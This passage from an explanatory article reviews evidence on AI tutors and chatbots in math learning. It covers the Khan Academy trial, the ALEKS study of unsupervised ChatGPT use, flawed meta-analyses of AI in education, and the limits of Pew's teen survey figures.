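The other trial, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), tested Khan Academy, an online learning program, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, over two years. Students in 18 schools used them during daily remedial math sessions. Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, reports that the comparison group had other digital math programs and small-group teaching. Over a school year, students assigned to Khan Academy gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than the comparison group, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the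 53rd.

The chatbot itself may have contributed little to that gain, which was similar to the gains from practicing on Khan Academy. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but LA School Report quotes the researchers as saying "engagement was thin". According to a summary from EdWorkingPapers, which published the study, students largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

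A teen at home who gets tired of a chatbot that only gives hints can open ChatGPT in another tab. In the Turkish trial, students could not open other websites, and staff were in the room to stop them from trying.

### What happened outside the experiments

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of ordinary, unsupervised chatbot use. They analyzed 3.2 million interactions between US students, from fifth grade to college, and the math platform ALEKS. Some problems were plain text, which is easy to paste into a chatbot, while others relied on graphs, which are harder to enter.

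After ChatGPT's release, students' behavior changed more on text problems than on graph problems, as we would expect if they were using chatbots to skip the work. When unsupervised, older students spent less time on text problems relative to graph problems. On later supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer to text problems fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. For a problem that 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, that is a fall to about 53%.

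The study covers nearly three years of real schoolwork, far longer than most of the trials, but the researchers could not see whether any particular student used a chatbot and inferred use from the type of problem. Something else might have made text problems harder for students over the same period, but it would also have to account for students spending less time on them only when unsupervised. Newer chatbots can read a graph from a photo, so the comparison may understate the recent effect.

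### Why the large research summaries are unreliable

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to calculate an average effect. In *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, Sawchuk (2026) reports for Education Week that large meta-analyses of AI in education are "deeply flawed". *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, a professor at Indiana's Ivy Tech Community College. All 39 meta-analyses reported substantial benefits, but O'Neill examined 14 and found serious flaws, including impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist.

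Some of the underlying studies couldn't have measured the effect of AI on learning. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions, but the extra teaching could explain that result. In another, students who chatted with an AI program reported less anxiety, which isn't a measure of learning.

Journals may also have encouraged positive results. O'Neill found that two-thirds of calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, an analysis of 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses, found strong evidence of severe publication bias, meaning that favorable results are more likely to be published. Combining more studies doesn't correct this bias if those with unfavorable results are missing.

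O'Neill is now conducting his own meta-analysis. In 44 well-designed experiments, the effects ranged from very helpful to very harmful and averaged roughly zero, Barshay reports. The average can be near zero even when AI makes a difference, because gains in some experiments offset losses in others. Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, thinks it makes no sense to average all uses of AI in education. She compares it to asking whether math education works without saying how the math is taught.

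### One category for learning and copying

Pew's categories also combine different uses. The 43% of teens who had used a chatbot for help solving a math problem include both those who wanted an explanation and those who wanted only the answer. The trials suggest that teens who asked for explanations are more likely to have learned something.

Suppose, for illustration, that explanations raise a teen's later test score by 5 points and copying lowers it by 5. If half of the 43% copy and the rest use explanations, the average effect is zero. If four in five copy, the average is a loss of 3 points. Pew's figure would be 43% in both cases, so it can't show which teens gain or lose, or how many do. Figures from other surveys on how many teens take answers directly are a better guide.

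Pew's categories for researching and editing have the same problem. Pew also found that teens in lower-income households rely more heavily on chatbots, which could mean they are catching up or falling further behind. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI narrows or widens such gaps.

### How far the trials apply to US teens

Walker and colleagues reviewed 28 new studies of student tools, but only five took place in US elementary, middle or high schools. Their March review included no studies from such schools. The US trial in the table had just 58 high school students, and the two large Tennessee trials were in middle schools. Much of the other evidence comes from colleges. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) adds a favorable result, also from college students.

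Most of the trials were also short. Many tested students on the same day or within a week, so they can't show what happens to a teen who uses a chatbot for homework throughout high school. One trial with 85 Brazilian undergraduates found lower scores on a surprise test 45 days after students had used ChatGPT to prepare a presentation. Small losses could accumulate over several years, or students could make them up in class.

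Another limitation is that the trials used older models. The English trial used GPT-3.5 and the Turkish one GPT-4, both much weaker than the chatbots teens had when Pew surveyed them in fall 2025. Newer chatbots can explain problems more accurately, but they can also do more of a student's work. Without trials of current chatbots in US high schools, it isn't clear which change has mattered more for these teens.
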